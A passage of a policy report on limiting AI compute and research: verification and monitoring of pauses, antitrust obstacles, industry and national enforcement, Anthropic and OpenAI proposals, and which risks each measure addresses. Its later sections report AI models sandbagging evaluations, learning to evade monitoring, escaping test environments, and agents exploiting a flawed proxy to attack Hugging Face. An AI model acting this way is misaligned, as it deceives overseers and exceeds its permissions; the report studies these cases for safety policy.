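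They propose restricting the research that produces these gains. If restrictions cut the annual gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, then after two years the cap would permit only what now takes 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reaching the equivalent of today's 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than 11 years.

A ban on certain research is harder to verify than a limit on chips, because people can develop ideas without a data centre. Scher and colleagues think verification is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. These checks might catch an organised programme, but they would probably miss a few people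 working on theory.

A cap on research compute would slow some of this work by limiting experiments. Lifland prefers this to a rule that only delays training runs, because under that rule researchers would keep finding improvements they couldn't yet use. Developers could apply them all at once when the runs resumed, and rivals could steal them in the meantime.

### Less time to respond

Verification deters a breach only if the other side finds out soon enough to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time available to detect and respond to a breach shrinks during a pause. In the model, one country leads another by six months. Both stop capabilities research but continue safety research, and their stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. The follower normally makes progress through its own research and by adopting the leader's discoveries, which account for 81%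 of its progress at first.

If the follower secretly resumes research at the start of the pause, it takes 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it resumes after a year, it takes 8.61 months, because it has more chips by then. After two years, it takes 5.74 months. The leader has to detect the breach and restart its own research within that time, which shrinks even though the leader's visible lead hasn't changed. A rule requiring breaches to be detected within ten months would be adequate at first but too slow a year later.

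Gan then asks when both countries would willingly pay for enough monitoring. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, before paying for monitoring, and 1 if both race. A country that breaches the agreement gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time and 1 if it does. A breach stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches 32%, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

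A shorter response time requires more intensive monitoring to reach that 32%. Each country is 1.5 better off under the agreement than in a race, so it won't accept monitoring that leaves it worse off by more than 1.5.

| Months into the pause | Months for the follower to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
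| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the follower would need 6.89 months to catch up. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could sustain the agreement until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, they couldn't start the agreement. Either a two-month delay in restarting research or a chip stock that doubled every three months would bring the date forward to month 10.9. Gan assumes the stock doubles every six months, which is close to the seven months that Bug reports worldwide, though a single country's stock could grow at a different rate.

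Agreements between closely matched countries are harder to sustain. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. Shared safety commitments help by making cooperation more valuable. Gan estimates that the agreement could last until month 25.5 if the follower matched the leader's safety research and inspectors verified this.

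These dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration, so they don't predict how long a real treaty would last. With the much higher risks of catastrophe in the scenario behind the model, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breach, and the follower would know it.

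The model's standard for success is also low, because monitoring that is barely enough to deter a rational government would still miss 68% of breaches until it was too late. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would require monitoring that costs about 5.2, more than three times what either country gains from the agreement. A government that feared even one successful breach would therefore need much cheaper monitoring, or need to value the agreement more highly than in the example.

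Some of Gan's other assumptions make verification look easier than it may be. Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that monitoring costs only money, although a government may worry more about the secrets inspectors could learn. Gan also treats a breach as decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader, which makes verification look harder than it may be. In the main example, the leader still reaches the final level of AI first, at month 39.6, after the pause ends as scheduled, so the follower would have less reason to cheat if only the final result mattered.

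The time to respond shrinks in this model because the countries keep adding chips. A treaty that also froze their chip stocks would stop that decline, and inspectors would have fewer new chips to track. Scher and colleagues considered a treaty that would dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others much longer to intervene. They decided against this proposal because people would lose the use of existing AI models.

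## Who could impose a compute limit, and would the law allow it?

Enforcing a compute limit requires the authority to inspect developers and penalize any that exceed it. That authority could come from a contract among developers, an industry body with legal powers, a national law or an agreement between governments.

| Source of authority | Power to inspect | Penalty | Who can leave | What exists in December 2026 |
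|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract among developers | Whatever access the members grant | Damages or expulsion, if the contract is legal | Any member, on the contract's terms | No joint cap; Anthropic and OpenAI each admit outside evaluators |
| Self-regulatory body with legal powers | Examinations and investigations of every member | Fines, suspension or a ban on operating | Only a company that gives up frontier development | The Frontier Model Forum, which companies join voluntarily |
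| National law | Whatever the law grants a regulator | Fines or an order to stop training | A company that moves abroad, unless the law follows it | Compute thresholds and reporting duties, but no cap |
| Agreement between states | Inspectors whom each government admits | Trade restrictions, or the other side resuming its own work | Any state, usually after giving notice | A US–China hotline for reporting incidents |

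Developers could write a contract faster than Congress could pass a law, but in the United States the contract might be illegal.

### Why a joint cap may break antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts read this as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints, and they judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But some agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without considering why the companies made them.

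Agreements to restrict output are normally illegal per se. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause this way, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. A joint compute cap would run the same risk. A cap on the share of compute used for research looks a little safer, since developers might sell more of their existing models. But the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could also object to an agreement that slows innovation, and a research cap would make customers wait longer for better models.

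A common test method should normally get the fuller analysis of the rule of reason, because developers that agree on how to test a model can still decide for themselves what to build and when to sell it. Holland & Knight similarly distinguish companies that invest jointly in safety research but set their own timelines from companies that agree to slow down together.

An evaluation standard becomes legally riskier once developers promise to act on the results. Under a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on that model and notify the other developers, which would pause work on similar models. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and a high risk if they sign a formal agreement. The scheme would be easier to defend if each company signed a separate contract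 with the same auditor, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work, much as it would under a direct agreement.

Good intentions may not protect AI developers from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers could reply that the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought their products. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing that in court.

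If a court found that a joint cap had cost customers $2 billion, the developers could owe them treble damages, which are three times the harm, or $6 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials approve of the agreement.

Developers need a written limit, inspections and penalties to trust each other to follow a compute cap. These also help prove that the developers made an agreement, which makes the cap easier to challenge in court. A developer can avoid this problem by adopting a cap on its own, but then nothing stops its rivals from using more compute.

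### Existing protection and proposed safe harbours

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives developers some protection for joint research. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual harm, which would be $2 billion in the example above. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), an earlier article by Felstead, suggests that well-drafted safety projects could qualify, because the act covers experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would help with a shared test much more than with a shared cap.

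The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats for security purposes. It might cover a warning that an AI agent had exploited a software flaw, but not a promise to use fewer chips.

Felstead suggests that Congress could extend the research act to output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, if they are transparent, temporary and open to review. Congress could limit this safe harbour to specific triggers, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability. A pause after a failed test would fit those terms, but a permanent compute cap would be harder to fit because it applies before anyone has found a danger in a particular model.

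Officials could also give developers some reassurance without Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and have since opened an inquiry into the subject. New guidelines could explain when the agencies would judge a safety agreement under the rule of reason. Developers can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Neither new guidelines nor a review would stop a state or a customer from suing.

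A law requiring developers to obey a compute limit would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that follow a legal order aren't conspiring. The easiest legal way for developers to get a joint cap is therefore to have the government impose it.

### An industry body with legal powers

Congress could let an industry body write some of the rules. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes copying the US securities industry, where firms that trade for customers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes rules, inspects its more than 3,000 member firms, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. Firms can appeal the commission's rulings to a federal court.

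Under Thomas's plan, a new federal agency would supervise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes every major frontier developer except xAI. Companies above certain levels of compute, revenue or research spending would have to join. The law would let members set common standards without antitrust liability, and the agency would have the final say. The Forum could suspend a model that broke its rules, and in extreme cases shut a company down.

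Thomas's examples of possible rules include minimum testing periods and a minimum share of revenue spent on safety, but no compute cap. If Congress also gave the body power over compute, it could adjust a cap much faster than legislators could. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect immediately, and larger ones often take a few months. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a cap on training runs would have to fall by about 24% every three months to stay equally strict.

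The members would be less suited to choosing the cap. They might all want accurate tests, but a company with many chips would prefer a cap on the share used for research, while a smaller rival might prefer a fixed limit that restricted only the leaders. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members, each with a seat on the board, and acknowledges that such a small group would concentrate power. He would add independent directors, protect whistleblowers and rely on the agency to intervene. The agency should probably set the cap, with the industry body advising on how to measure compute.

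### Writing the limit into national law

A national law could give a regulator the same powers without an industry body. Legislators would have to decide whether it applied to models or companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating large developers as companies, as governments do with banks and insurers. They point out that rules tied to a model's training compute can quickly become outdated, and that a system's risks increasingly depend on the software around the model and the compute used to run it. These points support a cap on a company's research more than a cap on one training run.

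In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects the government to try to slow AI development eventually, because either the speed of progress or continuing incidents will alarm policymakers. He warns that they will use a flawed method unless someone has developed a better one by then. AI companies have made several proposals, but few would limit compute.

### What Anthropic has promised and requested

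On 12 September, Amodei (2026) set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was continuing access for outside evaluators, and Anthropic committed only to this step. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment.

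In the second step, developers might jointly limit several things, including compute. Amodei acknowledged that this could require the government to mediate or waive antitrust restrictions. For the third step, he suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he compared this to the SALT treaties, which limited US and Soviet nuclear missiles, and thought it was barely possible. Such a limit would be harder to verify by satellite than the SALT limits were, because satellites could count missile silos but can't see what software a data centre is running.

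Altman and Musk both supported the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release what they developed. Withholding a new model would protect the public from its misuse but leave the developer free to use it for research.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei turned to federal law and proposed five principles:

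- Developers would assess a new model's risks before they began training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, with exceptions for safety work.
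- Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that, for the last principle, Amodei considered a limit on the compute companies use to advance capabilities but preferred capability thresholds. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* reports that he would leave the specific values to a qualified agency and apply the law only to frontier companies. Under his proposal, states could go further than the federal law in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

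The waiting period would limit which models can do research, but not the chips they run on. Suppose a developer finishes a much better model every 120 days. With a 90-day wait, each model could work on its successor for only 30 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would leave 106 days. Lifland and colleagues suggest about nine months, which would prevent a model from helping with its immediate successor at all.

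Anthropic has also voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing and that the company will extend the delay if its security and safety work isn't good enough by January. Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and says no incident caused the delay.

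Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify either the original start date or the new one. It also notes that Anthropic had disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in its stock market filing of 26 October. The filing is better evidence than the essay, because a false statement to investors can have legal consequences. But it shows only that Anthropic postponed a run, and the company decides when to start it.

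Legislation could make such measures compulsory, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that required risk reports and tests would achieve much by themselves. He suspects that xAI or Meta could satisfy almost any reporting rule without taking it seriously. Amodei's proposed power to block training would partly answer this objection, if a regulator were willing to use it on a company whose reports looked adequate.

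### What OpenAI has proposed

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Amodei within hours. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people could still monitor what a model was doing. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

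The statement doesn't mention a compute cap, an enforcer or a penalty. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and said the details would matter a lot. The firmest new step is OpenAI's decision to publish its progress on perplexity, which it wants to use alongside other evaluations to set the thresholds.

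Perplexity is difficult to compare across companies because models can divide the same text into different numbers of pieces. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Suppose two models both assign a page a probability of 1 in 2³⁰⁰. If one divides the page into 100 pieces and the other into 150, their perplexities are 8 and 4, although they predict the page equally well. UA.News reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that companies calculate the measure differently. A shared limit would therefore need a common evaluation protocol first.

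| Measure | Status | Does it limit compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI; Amodei wants a law | No |
| Joint limits among democratic countries' developers | Request | Possibly, as one option |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Under way, with no permanent promise | It changes the date of one run, not its size |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Trial | No, it limits which models can do research |
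| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Request | No, for the same reason |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Request | No, he prefers them to a compute cap |
| OpenAI's limits relative to people | Request | No |
| Publishing perplexity | Promised by OpenAI | No |

The two companies' support for slowing down is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a compute cap. Their statements more strongly suggest that they want common rules. OpenAI says that pausing training in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other developers followed comparable standards.

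### Would a US limit hand the lead to China?

A US law can bind every American developer, but it can't make Chinese developers slow down. Many people therefore expect that Chinese developers would continue at the same speed and eventually take the lead. ChinaTalk replies that Chinese developers would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. The strength of that argument depends on how much copying helps them.

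IFP estimates that the leading US developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute, this should give the US a lead of about 13 months, but the lead in released models is only seven. IFP attributes the difference mainly to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. ChinaTalk adds other advantages of being behind, such as buying training data for much less a few months later. It also thinks the US lead is about two months longer than released models suggest, because American companies hold their best models back for longer.

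By a rough calculation, whether the US keeps its lead depends on this copying. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, a 16-fold advantage worth 13 months is four doublings of 3.25 months each. Cutting the research share of compute from 64% to 15% would then set US developers back about 6.8 months. The US would still lead by about six months, close to today's visible gap, if Chinese developers could no longer gain from copying, but the lead would disappear if copying still gained them 6.5 months.

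The result would probably fall somewhere in between, because Chinese developers would have less to learn as they caught up. The US would keep less of its lead if Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year's delay is right. The two figures rest on different assumptions about how compute turns into progress, and nobody has tested either against a real cap.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could make up for a shortage of chips by finding more efficient methods, because companies with more compute can run more experiments. That argument is weaker under a research cap, which would reduce how many experiments American companies could run.

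US companies are also trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But a customer who uses a model to write software can still see the code and many of the actions the model takes, and can train another model on them. Better defences would make a US cap safer, but they wouldn't affect Chinese research that doesn't depend on American models.

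Delaying releases would risk less of the US lead. If US companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese developers would wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk points out that this isn't pacing, because companies would keep developing more capable models internally.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are more cautious about slowing down because they aren't certain that the benefits outweigh the disadvantages and worry that the government could regulate badly. They recommend extending the US lead over China first, which would give the US more time to manage risks and a stronger position in negotiations. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, and Diario TI reports that he would limit Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. These measures could preserve some of the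 lead under a cap, but they might also make China less willing to join one.

### The prospects for an agreement with China

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that the American and Chinese governments both have reasons to refuse an enforceable agreement. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it has little reason to accept international limits on them. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. International institutions are too weak to impose an agreement on either country. Chatham House thinks serious cooperation may come only after a crisis makes inaction worse than coordination.

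Amodei's first essay drew negative reactions in both the US and China. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

The two governments have nevertheless made a start. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the steps the White House took around a Chinese state visit in September to establish an incident reporting hotline with China and encourage further cooperation. A hotline requires much less of either country than a compute cap, because neither has to reveal how many chips it has or admit an inspector. Each also benefits from hearing about an attack by AI agents that might reach its own networks.

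Verification methods that reveal less could answer part of China's objection, for example by checking how chips are used without showing inspectors the model. But they wouldn't give either government a reason to want a limit. An American cap could make an agreement more attractive to Washington, which would then want China to accept the same restriction. It could also weaken Washington's bargaining position, because China would already be getting an American slowdown without giving up anything.

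### Would limits protect the leading companies?

Critics suspect that the leading developers want rules because smaller rivals would find them harder to follow. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes regulation for its own benefit. AI Central makes the same charge about the White House Accord. The accord's signatories already have the safety teams and board committees it calls for, so a law based on it would require few changes from them, while smaller developers would have to create those teams and committees. AI Central also reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sees the companies' safety campaign as an attempt to keep out competitors. That could make the FTC reluctant to offer the antitrust protection a joint cap would need.

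In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition could cause serious harm but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, whereas developers are making their case openly to a public that distrusts them. Thomas adds that compliance costs are small compared with the billions of dollars needed to build a frontier model. But a rule that cost each company $20 million a year would take 0.2% of a $10 billion budget and 20% of a $100 million one, so Thomas's reply works only if the law exempts smaller developers, as Amodei's proposal would.

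A compute cap could protect leading companies even if complying cost nothing. Suppose the leader has a million H100-equivalents and a challenger has 100,000, and without a cap each would use 64% of its compute for capabilities research.

| Limit | Leader | Challenger | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 640,000 for research | 64,000 for research | The leader has ten times as much |
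| 15% of each company's compute | 150,000 for research | 15,000 for research | The leader still has ten times as much |
| 50,000 H100-equivalents for research | 50,000 for research | 50,000 for research | The leader loses its advantage in research compute |
| A ban on large training runs that spares existing models | Keeps selling its large model | Can't train one | The leader may face no new rival |

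The charge is therefore strongest against a ban that spares existing models, and weakest against a fixed limit on research compute. But a fixed limit would create another danger, because companies that had been far behind would catch up, which could make the race closer. A share cap avoids that danger but keeps the companies in their current order, so the leaders have a reason to prefer it and their rivals have a reason to be suspicious of it.

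## Which AI safety problems can each approach address?

Roughly speaking, for large new models, standards address missing information and compute caps address racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues sort AI risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks, which come from the incentives around a technology. Under this division, tests and incident reports would reduce accidents and misuse, and a cap would stop competition from making all developers careless. The division fails for small models, for models that already exist, and when news about a rival changes how fast a company moves.

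### Capabilities that advance faster than safety research

A cap on research compute addresses this problem directly by delaying dangerous capabilities, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe the counterargument that alignment research may depend on frontier models, because results from weak models may not carry over to much stronger ones. If a cap delayed the next generation of models by two years, and half of all alignment progress came from studying new generations, the delay would produce only as much progress as one year of ordinary alignment research.

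Much useful preparation doesn't need better models, though. Companies can secure their data centres, and DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

An evaluation protocol can measure how far safeguards lag behind capabilities, but a developer that learns the gap is widening still has the same reasons to hurry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey with contributions from over 100 experts, warns that a company may lose customers to a less careful rival if it delays a release for more testing.

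Information can nevertheless change the speed of a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense for a country that is certain its rival will race, but they doubt that anyone can be certain and argue that each side can influence the other. In the stag hunt described earlier, a developer should hold back if it thinks there is at least an even chance that its rival will too. An audited report that raised its estimate of that chance from 40% to 60% would slow it down, and the opposite change would speed it up. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before could speed up Anthropic's rivals in this way.

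An incident report could slow developers by showing them that a danger is closer than they thought. So far, there is better evidence that information changes developers' safeguards than that it changes their speed. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers in 2025 couldn't rule out through testing that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they added protections and still released the models.

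### Dangerous capabilities that nobody has noticed

A common evaluation protocol is most useful here. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a weapon, the developer can add filters, restrict access or withhold the model. The 2025 releases show that developers sometimes act on such results, but each company decides how to respond to a bad result. Under the frameworks Bengio and colleagues compare, OpenAI would halt development at its highest risk level until its safeguards met a set standard, while Amazon would only keep the model from the public until it had suitable protections.

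*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes common thresholds for misuse based on expected harm, which depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. It offers a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, but its threshold for biological weapons still lacks expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of making one. Developers could therefore agree on how to test for biological risks well before they know which result should stop a release.

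A compute cap reduces the number of new large models that might have hidden capabilities. It reveals nothing about the models developers already have.

### False reassurance

A weak test can be worse than no test if people relax when a model passes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Without a test, the developer releases it with safeguards that prevent three-quarters of the harm, so the expected harm is 5% of what an unprotected dangerous model would do. With a test, the developer withholds the model if it fails and drops the safeguards if it passes. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models leaves a 4% chance of releasing one without safeguards, so the expected harm falls from 5% to 4%. A test that catches only 30% leaves a 14% chance, so the expected harm nearly triples.

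Several findings suggest that tests can miss a lot. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in some experiments models scored lower when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Harm can also depend on details that benchmarks don't measure. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warm made errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

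A shared protocol could lead every developer to miss the same dangers. If two tests each miss 30% of dangerous models for unrelated reasons, a dangerous model will pass both only 9% of the time. If the second assessor repeats the first test, the figure stays at 30%. Developers could reduce this risk by sharing a core set of tests and letting each assessor add others. Incident reports would also help if they recorded which tests the model had passed before the incident.

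Testing itself can cause accidents. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of AISI's routine cyber tests. In October 2026, AISI described changes to make its testing environment more secure. A protocol that requires more tests also has to specify how testers contain the model.

### Loss of control during training and internal use

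Loss of control occurs when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues explain that for this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and an environment that gave it the opportunity.

An evaluation protocol can test whether a model is able to behave harmfully and whether it tends to. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through the software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such comparisons require testing each model in the same way. But a developer that trains a model until it passes may only teach it to hide the behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising attempts to evade oversight can produce models that evade the monitoring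 instead.

Incident reports are better at exposing weaknesses in the environment, such as the flawed proxy that OpenAI's agents exploited before attacking Hugging Face. But they depend on someone noticing what happens inside the company. One of the research priorities in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is infrastructure that would make outside authorities aware of internal deployments above regulatory thresholds, so regulators can't yet count on having it.

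A compute cap limits how capable the next model becomes, and a cap on research compute also limits how much work AI agents can do on its successor. Neither cap limits the agents' permissions. OpenAI's agents ran on models that already existed, and a smaller research compute budget wouldn't have repaired the proxy.

A cap is more relevant to the severe scenarios, in which a much more capable system defeats every attempt to contain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems couldn't do this. However, their evidence was published before December 2025, and the incidents of 2026 make that judgement less certain.

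### Biological and cyber misuse

A developer can reduce misuse by training its model to refuse harmful requests and by controlling who has access. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, reports that every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way, and that protection varied across companies. Testing every company's safeguards the same way would show regulators which company was the easiest target. Attackers could use the results too, so assessors might need to keep the details confidential until the company had fixed the problem.

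A cap on training runs would come too late to keep some dangerous abilities out of AI models. According to AISI, models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time by December 2025, up from 9% in late 2023. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. A cap could delay further improvements, but attackers would still have today's models. The cap would also hold back defenders, who use similar abilities to find and repair software flaws.

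Some misuse doesn't require a large model. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company, used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours. The model predicted that many were far more toxic than the nerve agent VX. A compute cap on frontier developers would not have applied to such a company. The molecules were only predictions, and an attacker would still have had to make them and turn them into a weapon.

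An evaluation protocol written for frontier models would also not cover such tools. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse. Of that 23%, 61.5% were fully open source, or about 14% of all the highest-performing tools. In another survey, only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. A protocol could cover these tools if it applied to particular uses, regardless of model size.

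Small general models create a similar problem, because a compute limit low enough to stop malicious campaigns that use them would stop ordinary work first. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimated the compute needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten Nvidia V100 chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or transcribing customer calls needed more compute than any of the campaigns. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out the campaigns successfully.

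Reports of misuse would help companies recognise an attacker who moves from one service to another. They would rarely cover someone who runs a model on a private computer, because no company would see the activity.

### How well compute predicts danger

Compute is most useful as an indicator of dangers that require a model near the frontier, such as the automation of AI research. It is a poor indicator of dangers that smaller models can also pose, such as searching for toxins or cloning voices.

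*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists several advantages of basing rules on training compute. For example, regulators can measure it fairly reliably, and companies that operate data centres may be able to check it. But the report advises against using it alone, partly because training compute doesn't show how widely people will use a model.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that researchers disagree about compute thresholds. Some support them if regulators design them well, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would combine them with more direct measures of risk, such as evaluation results. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues against making evaluations the main threshold because evaluations can't account for every risk.

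A compute threshold can miss dangerous models, whether it is used to select models for testing or to cap training. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and 20 models exceed the threshold, including eight of the dangerous ones. If assessors test only those 20, they save 80% of the work but miss two dangerous models. If a cap at the same level stops developers from training the 20 large models, it prevents eight dangerous models and 12 harmless ones, but the two smaller dangerous models still exist.

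Compute is also a worse guide to a model's capabilities when developers can improve the model without much more training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three ways to do this. A developer can give a model more compute when it answers a question, train a smaller model on a larger one's output, or fine-tune an existing model, which usually takes less than 1% of its original training compute.

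MIRI's draft treaty would cap post-training at 10²³ FLOP, which is 1% of the compute used to train a 10²⁵ FLOP model. Fine-tuning that model with less than 0.1% of its training compute, or 10²² FLOP, would fall below the level at which the treaty's monitoring begins. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the existing compute thresholds it reviewed impose no duties based on the compute a model uses after training. It recommends treating training compute as a first screen.

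Efficiency gains add to the problem. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year for how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the size of a training run probably won't remain a good enough proxy for danger, but that restricting large runs may still make high-stakes situations somewhat safer.

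Ideally, Lifland and colleagues would limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and the government might require each company to keep its existential risk below, for example, 1% per month. A company would then have a reason to choose a safer algorithm even if it needed ten times as much compute, whereas a compute cap would discourage that choice. But a risk of 1% a month compounds to about 11% a year, and assessors would struggle to tell 1% from 2%. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that such subjective judgements would also leave more room for government malice or incompetence.

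### Repeated accidents

A format for reporting incidents can reduce repeated accidents if other developers recognise a reported weakness in their own systems and fix it in time. One report could prevent many accidents, because a few models support products in healthcare, finance, education and other sectors. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one of these models can affect every product that depends on it. They also find that the lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to tell how well current safety practices work, so the size of the benefit is still unknown.

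A developer may report more accidents because it monitors its agents more closely. Suppose two developers each have 100 escapes from test environments in a year. One monitors its agents closely and reports 80 escapes, while the other notices and reports only 20. A regulator that compared the totals would think the more careful developer was four times as dangerous. The reporting format should therefore record how closely the developer monitored its agents and how long the agents ran.

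Developers could also base tests on accidents. For example, after a model escapes through a faulty proxy, they could put a similar flaw in a secure test environment and check whether later models exploit it.

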